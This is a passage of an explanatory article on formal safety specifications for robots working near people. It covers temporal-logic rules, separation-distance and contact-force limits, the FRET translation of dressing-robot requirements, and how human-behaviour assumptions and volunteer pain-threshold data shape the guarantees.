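# Formal safety specifications for robots that work near people, and the problem of modelling human behaviour

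## What a safety specification says about the robot and assumes about the person

A formal safety specification is a statement, in logic or mathematics, of what a robot must never do near a person, exact enough for a computer to check a design against it. It comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves or refutes claims about how a system can behave. Engineers have long applied these methods to aircraft controls, and now also apply them to robots that work within reach of people, such as arms on assembly lines, machines that help patients walk, and self-driving cars among pedestrians. Any safety guarantee for these robots depends on the person's behaviour as well as the robot's. Engineers design the robot but have to make assumptions about the person, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in those assumptions.

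A robot arm and a worker are on opposite sides of a factory table. The worker sets a metal housing in a fixture, the arm drives in four screws, and the worker lifts the housing out and sets down the next. The moving arm must never strike the worker. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. The housing must eventually get its screws, which is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. An arm that stands still all day meets the first requirement but fails the second. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same tension with a car that has to join a highway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but that is impractical on a busy road.

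### One rule in words and in symbols

In words, the safety rule for the table might read: at every moment, if the arm and the worker are touching, the arm is at rest. To turn this into something a computer can check, engineers use a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build it up from atomic propositions, statements that are simply true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is at a safe distance from a human". Two operators do most of the work. G means "always, from now on", and F means "at some time in the future". With "touching" and "at rest" as propositions, the rule becomes

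G (touching ⇒ at rest)

and the matching liveness property is

G (housing placed ⇒ F screws driven).

These formulas belong to linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events but not how much time passes between them. Signal temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so that F with the interval 0 to 30 seconds means "within 30 seconds". It works on continuously varying quantities such as distance, and it gives each run a score, called robustness. If a rule requires the arm to stay at least 0.2 m from the worker at all times, a run whose closest approach was 0.25 m scores +0.05 m, and a run whose closest approach was 0.15 m scores −0.05 m. The score for an "always" rule comes from the worst moment of the run, which is appropriate when a single blow counts as failure.

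The safety rule mentions the worker, and no controller governs the worker. Software can make the arm brake but cannot hold back a hand. Any proof of the rule therefore needs a human model, the part of the analysis that sets down what the person may do and sometimes how likely each action is. The simplest human model is a single number, a top speed. Engineers then use assume-guarantee reasoning: they prove that the system is safe provided that its surroundings, here the worker, keep to the stated assumption. Tumova and colleagues give the general shape as an implication from assumptions to goal. For the table it reads

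G (worker's speed ≤ 1.6 m/s) ⇒ G (touching ⇒ at rest).

The part of the formula to the right of the middle arrow is a requirement on the robot's behaviour, and the part to the left is an assumption about the person. Proving the whole formula gives no evidence that the assumption is true.

### Keeping apart, or touching gently

Industry has two main ways of making the right-hand side true. Both appear in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most of that specification is now part of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot installations.

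Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. In the simplest version, a light curtain surrounds the robot, and the robot halts when anything crosses it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes how the required separation shrinks as engineers use more information. If they know the braking time at each speed and assume a limit on how fast people move, they can place the curtain closer to the robot. If sensors track the person continuously, the robot can start again once the person steps back. The methods that allow the smallest separation compute reachable sets, which are all the positions that the robot and person could occupy after a given time, and let the robot keep moving with someone about 0.2 m away.

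At the centre of all this is a distance, the shortest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. In simplified form,

S = K × T + D + C

where K is the assumed speed of the person, T the time the robot needs to react and come to rest, D the distance the robot itself travels towards the person in that time, and C a margin for sensor error and for limbs that get past the sensor before it responds. In one laboratory set-up, in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the robot took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s the human term K × T came to 0.85 m.

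For the table, suppose the arm approaches at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes evenly to a standstill over 0.4 s. T is then 0.5 s, and the arm covers 0.3 m before it stops. With a margin of 0.1 m and a worker who moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, the human term is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m, so the arm must start to stop at 1.2 m. If the worker's assumed maximum speed is 2.0 m/s instead, the human term becomes 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 m and the arm must start to stop at 1.4 m. The extra 0.2 m comes entirely from the change in the worker's assumed speed, since nothing about the arm has changed.

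Bricher and Müller (2025) study deep-learning methods for locating people near a robot. Where no sensor measures how fast a person is moving, they assume a speed of 1.6 m/s at separations above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s at smaller ones. These constants come from measurements of people walking and reaching.

The margin can be larger than the walking term. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the example of a robot with an overhead camera system and a total response time of 0.3 s. Walking accounts for 480 mm. If the cameras can reliably detect an object 55 mm across, they will detect an arm from the elbow up, so the guidance allows 388 mm for a forearm and hand already inside the zone, and the total is 973 mm. If they can detect only objects of 70 mm or more, a whole outstretched arm may be inside before the system responds,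 so the allowance rises to 850 mm and the total to 1,450 mm. The 15 mm difference in sensor resolution therefore adds almost half a metre of floor, more than twice what the table lost to the faster worker.

Power and force limiting starts from the opposite premise. The robot may touch the person while moving, as long as the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below a limit for the body part it touches. The rule for the table changes accordingly, from "touching implies at rest" to "touching implies a contact below the limit". *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats both principles as caps on the robot's speed, and for contact the cap follows from an energy balance. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k. Pressing the spring until the force reaches its limit Fmax stores an energy of Fmax²/2k, and the collision may deliver no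 more than that. A collision at speed v delivers at most ½mv², where m combines the effective mass of the robot with that of the body part. Setting the two equal gives

v = Fmax / √(m × k).

A robot must move more slowly if it is heavier or if it might hit a stiff part of the body, such as the forehead.

The human model has changed along with the principle. Engineers need to know how fast the worker can move to keep the arm and the worker apart, but to allow contact they need to know how heavy and stiff each part of the worker's body is and how much contact it can withstand. In the 2025 ISO standard, the annex on separation distance is normative, meaning it is part of what an installation must meet, while the annex on contact limits is informative.

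Many installations could combine distance monitoring with limits on contact force. Bricher and Müller built such a system around a small collaborative arm doing a screwing task. When a person comes near, the robot slows instead of stopping, so that a collision would stay within the contact limits for the nearest body part. This cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. Bricher and Müller present the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system, and their trials covered few people and one kind of task.

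### Four ways of gaining confidence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues group the techniques for checking whether a robot meets its specification into four approaches, which they rank by how exhaustively each covers the system's possible behaviours.

Synthesis is the most exhaustive approach. An algorithm takes the specification and generates a controller that satisfies it by construction. For linear temporal logic, as Tumova and colleagues explain, the algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the sequences of events the formula permits. It then combines this automaton with a map of what the robot can do and searches the result for an accepted path that can repeat for ever. If there is none, no controller can guarantee the specification on that map. When the robot doesn't control everything in the scene, the search becomes a game in which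 whatever lies outside its control is the opponent. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and harder versions of the problem scale even worse, so synthesis uses coarse models in which a worker is "at the table" or "away from the table" rather than a body with two arms and a centre of gravity.

Formal verification at design time starts with an existing controller. A model checker searches all of a model's behaviours for a violation of the specification, and a theorem prover reasons from axioms to establish whether a violation is possible. If the model checker finds no violation, the specification holds in every behaviour the model allows. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, such as a run in which the worker reaches in just after the sensor takes its reading. Engineers value counterexamples at least as much as proofs because each one points to a fault in the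 design or the specification.

A runtime monitor checks the specification while the robot is operating, and shuts the robot down or switches it to a safe mode if there is a violation. It checks only the behaviour that occurs, not every possible behaviour. Runtime monitoring is the easiest of the four approaches to add because it leaves the design unchanged. Engineers can also run the same monitor on simulations before the robot works near people, to estimate how often a rule is violated.

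Testing gives no formal guarantee, but it can be used in the most complex and realistic situations. Simulators can expose the robot to far messier human behaviour than a model checker could handle, and engineers track coverage, the range of situations they have tried so far.

More realistic specification languages are harder to work with, and more computing power alone would not fix this. Verification and synthesis are generally decidable for linear temporal logic, meaning that some procedure always finishes with an answer. Signal temporal logic is closer to how people and robots move because it includes continuous quantities and clock time, but verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for it, so no procedure can settle every question. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough and that projects need to combine several.

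The four approaches also differ in whether they can reveal errors in the human model. Synthesis and design-time verification assume the model is correct, so any errors in it carry over into their results. Monitoring can expose these errors because it records what the actual worker does. Testing can too, but only if real people take part, because a simulated worker behaves according to the assumptions about people built into the simulator.

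### People who differ, and who change

A single model more or less fits every robot arm of a given type. People are harder to model because they differ in size, age, strength, ability and experience, and they behave differently in a factory, a clinic and a kitchen. The same person also changes with tiredness, practice, familiarity or illness.

The standards deal with this partly by limiting which people they cover. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), standard 13855, sets how far safeguards must be from a hazard. It applies to people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling. It notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower than its values. The 2025 robot standard covers workplaces where the people allowed near the robot are working adults, and excludes healthcare, household products and places open to the public. These limits are also models of people,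 written in plain language. A proof that uses a standard's constants is subject to the same limits, so it would be a mistake to apply the proof to a hospital ward just because the robot arm is the same.

People inside the boundary still differ widely. When DGUV's research institute had twenty people work beside a virtual robot with an invisible detection zone, some broke into the zone much more often than others. The organisation describes, from its studies, cautious operators who keep an extra distance and others who optimise their routes and accept a violation if it reduces output only slightly. Body size also affects whether a detection zone works. The 2010 edition of the safeguarding standard allowed the zone to begin up to 300 mm above the floor. Of 43 school pupils aged at least 14, 41 could crawl underneath at that height, but only one could at 200 mm.

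People also differ in how easily they are injured. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) notes that most published impact experiments on cadavers used those of older adults, and that other researchers have had to work out scaling laws to relate injury tolerance to age. It also reports a study of whether a robot's movements made people flinch or start, in which gender, age, profession and attitude to technology had no significant effect, while people got used to the robot quickly. Flinching is a narrow measure, but the result is a reason not to treat variation in behaviour as a matter of sorting people into types. After ten hours with a robot, someone may behave more like other people with the same experience than as they did in their own first hour.

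The fullest account of why this is hard for formal methods is still the paper by Kress-Gazit and fourteen co-authors, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. They name three difficulties.

Designing specifications comes first because much of what people want from a robot is hard to express in positions and speeds. A rehabilitation robot should keep a patient upright without doing the patient's work, but "do not over-assist" has no obvious formula. People will trust a robot only if it also looks safe, which may require a larger gap than physics does. Specifications must also define failure, which can range from coming a little too close, a minor mistake, to dropping a load that robot and person are carrying together, which may damage the partnership for a long time. They also need an assumption about the person, which Kress-Gazit and colleagues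 want to support verification, be computationally tractable and capture what is distinctive about human beings. These demands conflict. For example, assuming only a top speed for the person makes computation easy but captures very little about human behaviour.

People also adapt. As operators grow familiar with a machine, they become less cautious, cut corners and pass closer to obstacles. People who come to trust an automatic system may give it less input. Some changes happen over hours, as when a person tires during the day, and others over months, as when a patient recovers or declines. The robot may be adapting at the same time, and then each can push the other towards habits that nobody designed. The paper suggests that the world's different driving cultures may have arisen from drivers adapting to one another in this way. This is a problem for verification because a proof refers to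 a fixed model, which may stop matching people's behaviour as they change.

Finally, on variability between people, the paper states that no model of a "typical" human exists and that even finding the parameters along which people vary seems nearly impossible. It leaves open how far designers should fit the model to an individual, and whether one simple model for everybody is enough for some purposes. Its example of a simple model is the one used in driver-assistance systems that watch the driver's eyes for staring or a lack of movement and suggest a break, since sleepiness looks much the same in everyone.

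The separation distance in a safety proof depends on people's maximum speed, not their average. If nobody at the table ever exceeds 1.6 m/s, variation below that speed does not matter, which explains why worst-case methods have advanced further than methods that try to predict people. But someone has to choose that maximum. If it is set at 3 m/s to cover someone who trips, the human term at the table becomes 1.5 m, the stopping distance becomes 1.9 m, and the arm stands still for the whole shift because the worker is always too close. The safety property holds, but the liveness property fails. With a lower maximum, the proof leaves out some movements that people do make, so variability still matters in deciding which ones to leave out.

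### A valid proof and a false assumption

The stopping distance at the table is 1.2 m, and the proof correctly shows that an arm obeying it will be at rest before a worker moving at up to 1.6 m/s can touch it. Suppose a screw rolls off the fixture and the worker lunges for it, hand first, at 2.0 m/s. The sensor registers the hand at 1.2 m, and the arm reacts after 0.1 s and brakes as designed. Hand and arm still meet about 0.45 s after detection, with the arm moving at 0.12 m/s. If sensor error had already used up the 0.1 m margin, they meet at about 0.41 s, with the arm moving at 0.24 m/s. If the worker has instead tripped and is falling forward at 3 m/s, they meet at 0.31 s even with the margin intact, and the arm is moving at 0.46 m/s, nearly half its working speed.

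The proof was correct. It established the formula "if the worker stays below 1.6 m/s, then the arm is at rest at any contact", and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The worker lunged at 1.6 m/s or faster, so the formula was still true even though the worker was hit.

At 0.12 m/s the blow may well do no harm, which is an argument for backing up the separation distance with force limits. A monitor could also check the assumption about the worker's speed and stop the arm as soon as the worker exceeds 1.6 m/s, at any distance. This helps when the worker starts to rush from 1.5 m away, because the arm then has room to stop. It does not help from 1.25 m, even if the monitor adds no delay, because the hand and the arm can together cover 1.3 m in the half second the arm needs to stop.

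A limit on the worker's speed is a relatively robust assumption, since a worker who grows careless over three months and starts leaning across the table may never exceed it. Designers who want the arm to stop less often have to assume more, for instance that the worker stays on the far side while the screwdriver is turning, or reaches in only after setting down a housing. Each added assumption gives the arm more working time, but a new, tired or over-familiar worker can fail to meet it.

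## Case studies in turning hazards into formal requirements

One rule was enough for the screwdriving table because the main danger there was being hit by a moving arm. A robot that helps someone into a jacket can harm or fail them in far more ways. Engineers look for these with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for anything that could go wrong in a task, and write the results in ordinary English. To translate the results into logic, they have to decide details that the English left open, such as how long a person can wait for help and how often the robot may fail to detect a coming collision.

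### Finding the hazards

In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) analysed a two-armed robot that helps people put on shoes, jackets and surgical gowns. To find robot errors, they drew the task as a flow chart with 20 nodes and applied five guide words to each: omission, commission, early, late and value. For example, applying "late" to the release of a sleeve would lead the analyst to consider an arm that is already moving away. To find user errors, they divided dressing into segments and listed what a person might do wrong in each, such as losing balance, getting tangled in the garment or changing their mind halfway. They identified 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors.

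The paper also warns that an emergency stop, which safety standards often recommend, suits factories but may hurt a person if the robot freezes while dressing them or helping them keep their balance.

Hazel Taylor and colleagues later used the hazards to write 146 requirements in English. They sorted these with the taxonomy from *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and Lozito, 2026), which was built from 361 requirements in 14 sources. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues then translated all 146 into logic over ten weeks, as described in *Plenty to FRET About* (2026). Two researchers wrote the formal versions, and two experts, one on robot-assisted dressing and one on the software, checked every one. Asking the dressing expert what unclear sentences meant took about ten hours. The work produced 117 distinct formal requirements.

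The number fell because different hazards often led to the same rule. For example, a user might obstruct the robot's path, or move while its gripper is close. Both hazards led to the rule that the robot must pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision. The researchers also split some requirements that contained several duties. In an earlier project on an aircraft engine controller, splitting had the larger effect, and 14 English requirements became 42 formal ones.

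Merging requirements can lose part of their meaning. Two English requirements were that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which requires the robot to stop the feedback once it has detected speech. A robot with a dead microphone satisfies this formula because it never detects speech, just as the formula for the table stayed true when the worker moved too fast.

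### One requirement from English to logic

The researchers used the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), open-source software from NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers type their requirements in FRETISH, a restricted English in which each part of the sentence has a fixed place. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes a sentence that starts with the scope, which is the mode of operation in which the requirement applies, and the condition that triggers it. The component that must act, the word "shall", the timing and the response follow. More recent versions also allow a probability. The scope, condition, probability and timing are optional. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", which is a very weak requirement for a safety response.

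One of the dressing requirements reads: "The robot shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop robot motion." In FRETISH it became

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

There is no scope, so the rule applies in every mode. From this sentence FRET generated a formula in linear temporal logic, which with shorter names is

G ((¬lost ∧ X lost) ⇒ X stopped) ∧ (lost ⇒ stopped)

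Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and X means "at the next step". The longer part covers a loss of tracking during the task. If the robot is tracking the user at one step but not at the next, its motion must be stopped at that next step. The shorter part covers a robot that is not tracking the user when it starts up.

"Immediately" therefore means at the same step of the model as the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this does not show that the physical robot responds without delay. The arm at the screwdriving table needed half a second to react and stop, and a dressing robot will also need some time.

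The formula is also weaker than the English suggests. It applies only at the step where tracking goes from present to lost, so a robot that halted for that one step and then carried on, still unable to see the user, would satisfy it. If the sentence had begun with "whenever" instead of "upon", the robot would have had to stay still for as long as tracking was lost. This difference is easy to miss, which is a good reason to use FRET's diagrams of each requirement and its example runs, whose inputs the writer can change to see when the requirement holds.

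The formula does not depend on whether the user has an arm in the sleeve when the robot halts, although Delgado Bellamy and colleagues thought a stop could do harm if the arm was in the sleeve.

### Thirty seconds, and nine times out of ten

Another of the English requirements is that the robot take corrective action "in a timely manner" when the situation calls for it. The researchers replaced "timely" with "within 30 seconds". In a different requirement "timely" became five ticks, or steps of the system's clock. A third requirement is that the robot detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy", and this became a probability of at least 0.9. In simplified form it reads

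G (potential collision ⇒ P≥0.9 [collision detected])

These numbers came from the dressing expert's experience of running laboratory experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report who took part, so it is unclear for whom the numbers hold. Thirty seconds may be fine for a healthy volunteer who can comfortably hold out an arm, but it is a long time for someone with a stiff shoulder whose arm is caught behind them in a twisted sleeve. A robot that freed them after 29 seconds would still meet the requirement.

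The people who need a dressing robot are probably harder to dress than typical volunteers. They include frail older people, some with memory or mobility problems, who may move unpredictably. Most research on dressing robots has avoided this difficulty. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) notes that, until recently, methods assumed the person's arm stays still. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), which presents a method for tight-fitting clothes, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it may not hold for elderly people.

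Taken literally, the 0.9 also allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. If a dressing session contained five potential collisions and the misses were independent, the robot would miss at least one in 41% of sessions. The misses may also be concentrated among a few users. Suppose the robot detects 95% of potential collisions with nine users out of ten, but only 45% with the tenth, whose tremor disrupts the tracking. If all ten have the same number of potential collisions, the robot detects exactly 90% overall. It would pass a test that pooled the users but fail one that assessed each user separately. The formula alone does not determine which test is right, because that depends on whether the probabilistic model behind it distinguishes between users.

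The assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s came from measurements, so anyone who doubts it can look up which people the researchers measured. The 30-second bound came only from one person's judgement. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that FRET can expose an ambiguity but cannot determine the correct bound, and they have published all the requirements with links to the original hazards. An occupational therapist who thinks 30 seconds is too long can find the number and object to it, which was hardly possible when the requirement was "timely".

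### Timing words, conflicts and gaps

Explicit time limits are rare, and only ten of the 117 requirements use "within". "Immediately" appears in 44 and "before" in 38, and these two groups make up 70.1% of the set. "Immediately" typically describes a reaction to something the user or robot has just done, while "before" puts events in order, as in the rule that dressing cannot be complete until the robot has dressed the person correctly.

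Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, found a different pattern in four earlier projects: the engine controller, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot arm for grasping spent rocket stages. The most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint", and none of the projects used "before" or "within". Robots that work closely with a person may well need more requirements about reactions and ordering, but one dressing project is not enough to establish that, and the earlier versions of FRET may not have offered every timing option.

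Even when a requirement says "immediately" and contains no number, its condition often depends on a threshold that affects people differently. In the formula, "potential collision detected" is either true or false, but a program in the robot has to decide how close the user's hand must come, and how fast, before it counts as a potential collision. With a sensitive setting, a user with a tremor might make the robot pause so often that it never finishes the job. A less sensitive setting lets it finish but leaves less time to react when someone swings an arm into its path.

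The researchers next checked whether the requirements were realisable, meaning that some robot could satisfy all of them at once. FRET divides the requirements into connected groups and passes each to Kind 2, a model checker. Among the safety requirements, Kind 2 terminated unexpectedly on one group and timed out on two others. It found four groups unrealisable from the first step because they lacked assumptions about the robot's starting state. Three other categories had the same gap, and one of these also had several timeouts. It remains unknown whether the requirements in the checks that timed out are compatible.

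The check also found real conflicts. One rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately if the command was ambiguous or there was a risk. Another required it to use a second channel, such as a gesture or a screen, before confirming an incomplete spoken command. A user who mumbles half an instruction could trigger both rules, and the robot would then have to confirm at once and also wait. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a rewording and reran the check, but did not report the outcome. They checked each category of rules separately, so they would have missed a conflict between, say, a safety rule and a communication rule.

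Realisability checking does not yet support probabilities, so FRET drops them from ten requirements for this step. For example, "detect a potential collision with a probability of at least 0.9" becomes "detect every potential collision". No real sensor can do this, so the check applies to an idealised robot.

### Handovers and manners

Other researchers have made the numbers adjustable. Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, in *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, describe how a robot gives an object to a person, or takes one, in signal temporal logic. They divide the handover into phases, such as reaching, transferring and retreating, and give each phase its own time limit. Leaving out the orientation of the gripper, the rule for reaching is

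G (handover signal ⇒ F[0, t₁] (distance from gripper to handover point < ε))

The user can change the time allowed (t₁) and the permitted error in position (ε) without changing the rest of the program. At each time step, an algorithm predicts where the person's hand is going and computes a movement that satisfies the formulas. If it finds none, the robot stops. The method guarantees that the robot will keep to its timing as long as the person's behaviour allows it. The formulas do not cover collisions with obstacles or between parts of the robot, though the paper explains how to add a rule for them.

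The researchers tested this in simulation, partly on recordings of people handing objects to each other. The recordings came from a public database of 18 volunteers, and they used only those in which the two people were already standing close together. The table gives the share of recorded giving movements for which the controller found a solution.

| Robot's top speed | t₁ = 1 s | t₁ = 2 s | t₁ = 3 s | t₁ = 4 s |
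|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 14.3% | 91.4% | 100% | not reported |
| 0.5 m/s | not reported | 2.9% | 82.9% | 97.1% |

With a two-second limit, halving the robot's speed makes a handover that nearly always works almost always fail. Designers can use figures like these to choose a time limit and see what share of movements it excludes. The figures describe how 18 people hand objects to another person, and people may well move differently when the receiver is a robot.

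*Timing-Specified Controllers with Feedback for Human-Robot Handovers* (Kshirsagar, Ravi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on a physical robot arm, let users set the time limits themselves. Participants packed mock vaccine vials, each of which had to change hands within a certain time, for example between one and four seconds. Two experiments, with 30 participants each, compared a new controller with a common older one. The controller that kept the gripper as close as possible to the person's hand caused fewer failures than the older one, and users preferred it. The controller that aimed for smooth movement caused more failures. Setting a limit in seconds did not guarantee fewer failures, because the result also depended on how the robot used the time it had. The human model assumed only that the hand stays where it is. In pilot trials, people had reached the handover point well before the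 robot and then waited for it.

Researchers have also applied signal temporal logic to more hazardous work. *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human–Robot Collaboration* (Silano, Afifi and colleagues, 2023) uses it to plan how a flying robot hands objects to people working on power lines.

For social norms, where order matters more than distance, researchers have used linear temporal logic. A norm against interrupting might read

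G ¬(person speaking ∧ robot speaking)

In a study by Porfirio and colleagues, users combined six short "micro-interactions" into a robot's package-delivery routine, which had to follow certain norms. The study tests whether people can design a routine that follows written norms, but not whether recipients find the robot polite.

A norm like this has no threshold to tune, but variation between people still affects it. Someone recovering from a stroke may pause for several seconds mid-sentence. If the software treats a one-second silence as the end of a turn, "person speaking" becomes false, and the robot can interrupt them without violating the norm. People can also disagree about which norms to choose. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that some people expect a robot to be assertive and others expect it to be meek.

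### Requirements that resist a fixed threshold

The requirement not to over-assist a patient is harder to write as a formula. Suppose a rehabilitation robot can measure what share of a patient's weight it is carrying, and its designers cap that share at 40%. In the first week after a stroke, a patient with only that much support might fall. By the eighth week, the robot could stay within the limit and still do work the patient should be doing. The patient may also lean on whatever support is available, so the measured share partly depends on the robot's own behaviour. The specification also needs a minimum level of support, because patients who get too little help become frustrated and give up. Both limits differ between patients and change as each one recovers.

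Some harm from over-assistance appears only over many sessions. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues give the example of help so frequent that the person comes to depend on it. Their five guide words apply to one step of one dressing task and would not reveal this dependence, so the researchers suggest adding a sixth, "periodically", and having healthcare experts assess the effects of repetition.

They also found hazards they classed as "annoyance", such as false alarms and badly timed actions. These injure nobody, but may distract users or reduce their trust in the robot. How much these hazards matter depends on the user's mood and how long the user has put up with the robot, and neither is easy to express as a true-or-false proposition.

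Personal preference is sometimes easier to deal with, because a single number can suit most people in one setting. In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025) had 20 people hand a water bottle to a robot arm, which began to reach for it at one of five different times. Participants largely agreed on the best time, which was 3.38 seconds after a chime told them to pick up the bottle. But the 3.38 seconds include the time people took to pick up the bottle and hold it out, which would be longer for someone with arthritis. Each participant made about 40 handovers, too few to find out whether the preference changes after a month with the robot.

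Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that fixed numbers will not be enough for robots controlled by foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data. They claim that whether a robot seems safe is subjective and depends on the person and the context. People and robots also adapt to each other, trust rises and falls, and social norms change. A robot can therefore respect every physical limit and still come to seem unsafe, which makes static thresholds "insufficient for sustained human-robot interaction". The paper cites other research to support this but reports no measurements of its own, so it does not show how quickly a threshold goes out of date.

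Kim and colleagues keep fixed limits in their design but object to relying on them alone. One layer monitors the robot and estimates the risk, and another can reject a plan or alter a movement. The second layer includes a gate that enforces physical limits on every command, and the foundation model cannot bypass it. Kim and colleagues also accept that methods which infer people's intentions or preferences provide no hard guarantee.

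The case for a fixed threshold is that people can check it. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how FRET turns requirements into specifications, which another tool uses to generate runtime monitors. Software could therefore time every corrective action against the 30-second limit. Explicit requirements also leave a record. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the industrial partner in the engine controller project found the FRETISH versions "much more clear" than the originals, and that the team recorded its reasons for each change next to the requirement. After an accident, an investigator could look up the threshold, the hazard behind it and the reason for choosing it. If the robot had been adjusting the threshold for three months, the investigator would also need a history of the adjustments, and any proof would have to cover the adjustment rule.

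A compromise is to fix a range and let the value vary inside it. The time limits for handovers already work much like this, since the user picks a value and the robot gives a warning if it cannot meet it. The value could also come from data, using methods Tumova and colleagues describe that learn the thresholds in a formula from examples of good behaviour. For the dressing robot, a carer might set the limit on corrective action between 5 and 30 seconds, shorter for a user in pain and longer for one who dislikes being hurried. The engineers would still need to find out whether 30 seconds is short enough for the frailest person the robot will dress.

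## Measurements on volunteers: how much contact hurts and how fast people move

The 30-second limit for the dressing robot came from one expert's laboratory experience. Limits on contact force have a firmer basis, because researchers in Germany and South Korea have pressed or struck nearly 400 volunteers until it began to hurt. The figures for how fast people approach a machine are harder to trace to data.

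### Pressing until it hurts

Under power and force limiting, the rule for a worker's breastbone trapped against the arm could be

G (arm pressing on breastbone ⇒ force ≤ 140 N)

where one newton (N) is roughly the weight of 100 grams. The 140 N comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the document usually called ISO/TS 15066, which lists limits for 29 places on the body. Its pressure limits, for contact with a small hard surface, come from tests on volunteers. Its force limits, for blunt contact, are estimates from earlier literature on pain and injury. The force limits for a brief impact are simply double those for clamping.

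The pressure limits are based on tests of 100 healthy volunteers in Mainz, described in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014). A machine pushed a square metal probe, about 14 mm across with rounded edges, against each of the 29 places. The force rose by 5 N per second, or by 2 N per second at the temple, chewing muscle and neck muscle. When the feeling of pressure turned into slight pain, the volunteer pressed a button and the probe withdrew. The researchers measured each place three times, for a total of 87 measurements per man and 84 per woman.

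This procedure imitates a hand slowly trapped between a robot arm and a table, but a moving arm can also strike someone and bounce off. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of both kinds of contact on 112 people, at 28 places on the body. The clamping tests used an algometer, a device that presses a probe against the body and records the force. The experimenter turned a crank to advance the probe by about 1 mm per second, and the volunteers released it with a switch when they first felt slight pain.

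For impacts, the researchers used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, roughly the range of mass a collaborative robot brings to a collision. The experimenter let it swing into the volunteer, caught it on the rebound and released it again from slightly higher. Each blow was 0.05 m/s faster than the last, or 0.01 m/s faster on the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The true threshold lay between the last two blows, so the researchers took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles beforehand. Some tests used the same square metal face as in Mainz, and others used a foam disc 30 mm across to represent a blunt surface.

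People tolerated more force from an impact than from clamping. For blunt contact, Behrens and colleagues calculated impact limits that were on average 1.8 times the clamping limits, with ratios from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the part of the body. Doubling the clamping limit to estimate the impact limit is therefore about right on average, but gives a value that is too high for some parts of the body.

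### The spread within each part of the body

Results varied widely between volunteers. At the chewing muscle, a tenth of the Mainz volunteers had reported pain by 9 N, half by 15 N and nine tenths by 26 N. At the tip of the index finger, the corresponding forces were 35, 58 and 102 N. In both places, the less sensitive volunteers could take about three times as much force as the more sensitive ones. For blunt clamping, Behrens and colleagues report a mean of 65 N at the breastbone (standard deviation 34 N) and 48 N at the temple (standard deviation 46 N).

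Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body and found an even wider range. At the neck muscle, the men's pain thresholds ranged from 24 to 447 N/cm².

Muttray and colleagues found that most of this variation is between people rather than between repeated measurements of the same person. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), three readings from the same man at the same spot typically varied by about 14%, so a person's threshold is fairly steady within a session. The Mainz team measured 40 of its volunteers again after a week or two, but none of these experiments followed workers through a tiring shift or a year beside a robot.

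Results also differ between laboratories. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, clamped 40 Korean men in their twenties and recorded the onset of pain and the most pain they could bear. The table compares their results with the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose and with the current specification. The figures are forces in newtons for slow, blunt clamping, and all except those in the ISO column are 75th percentiles.

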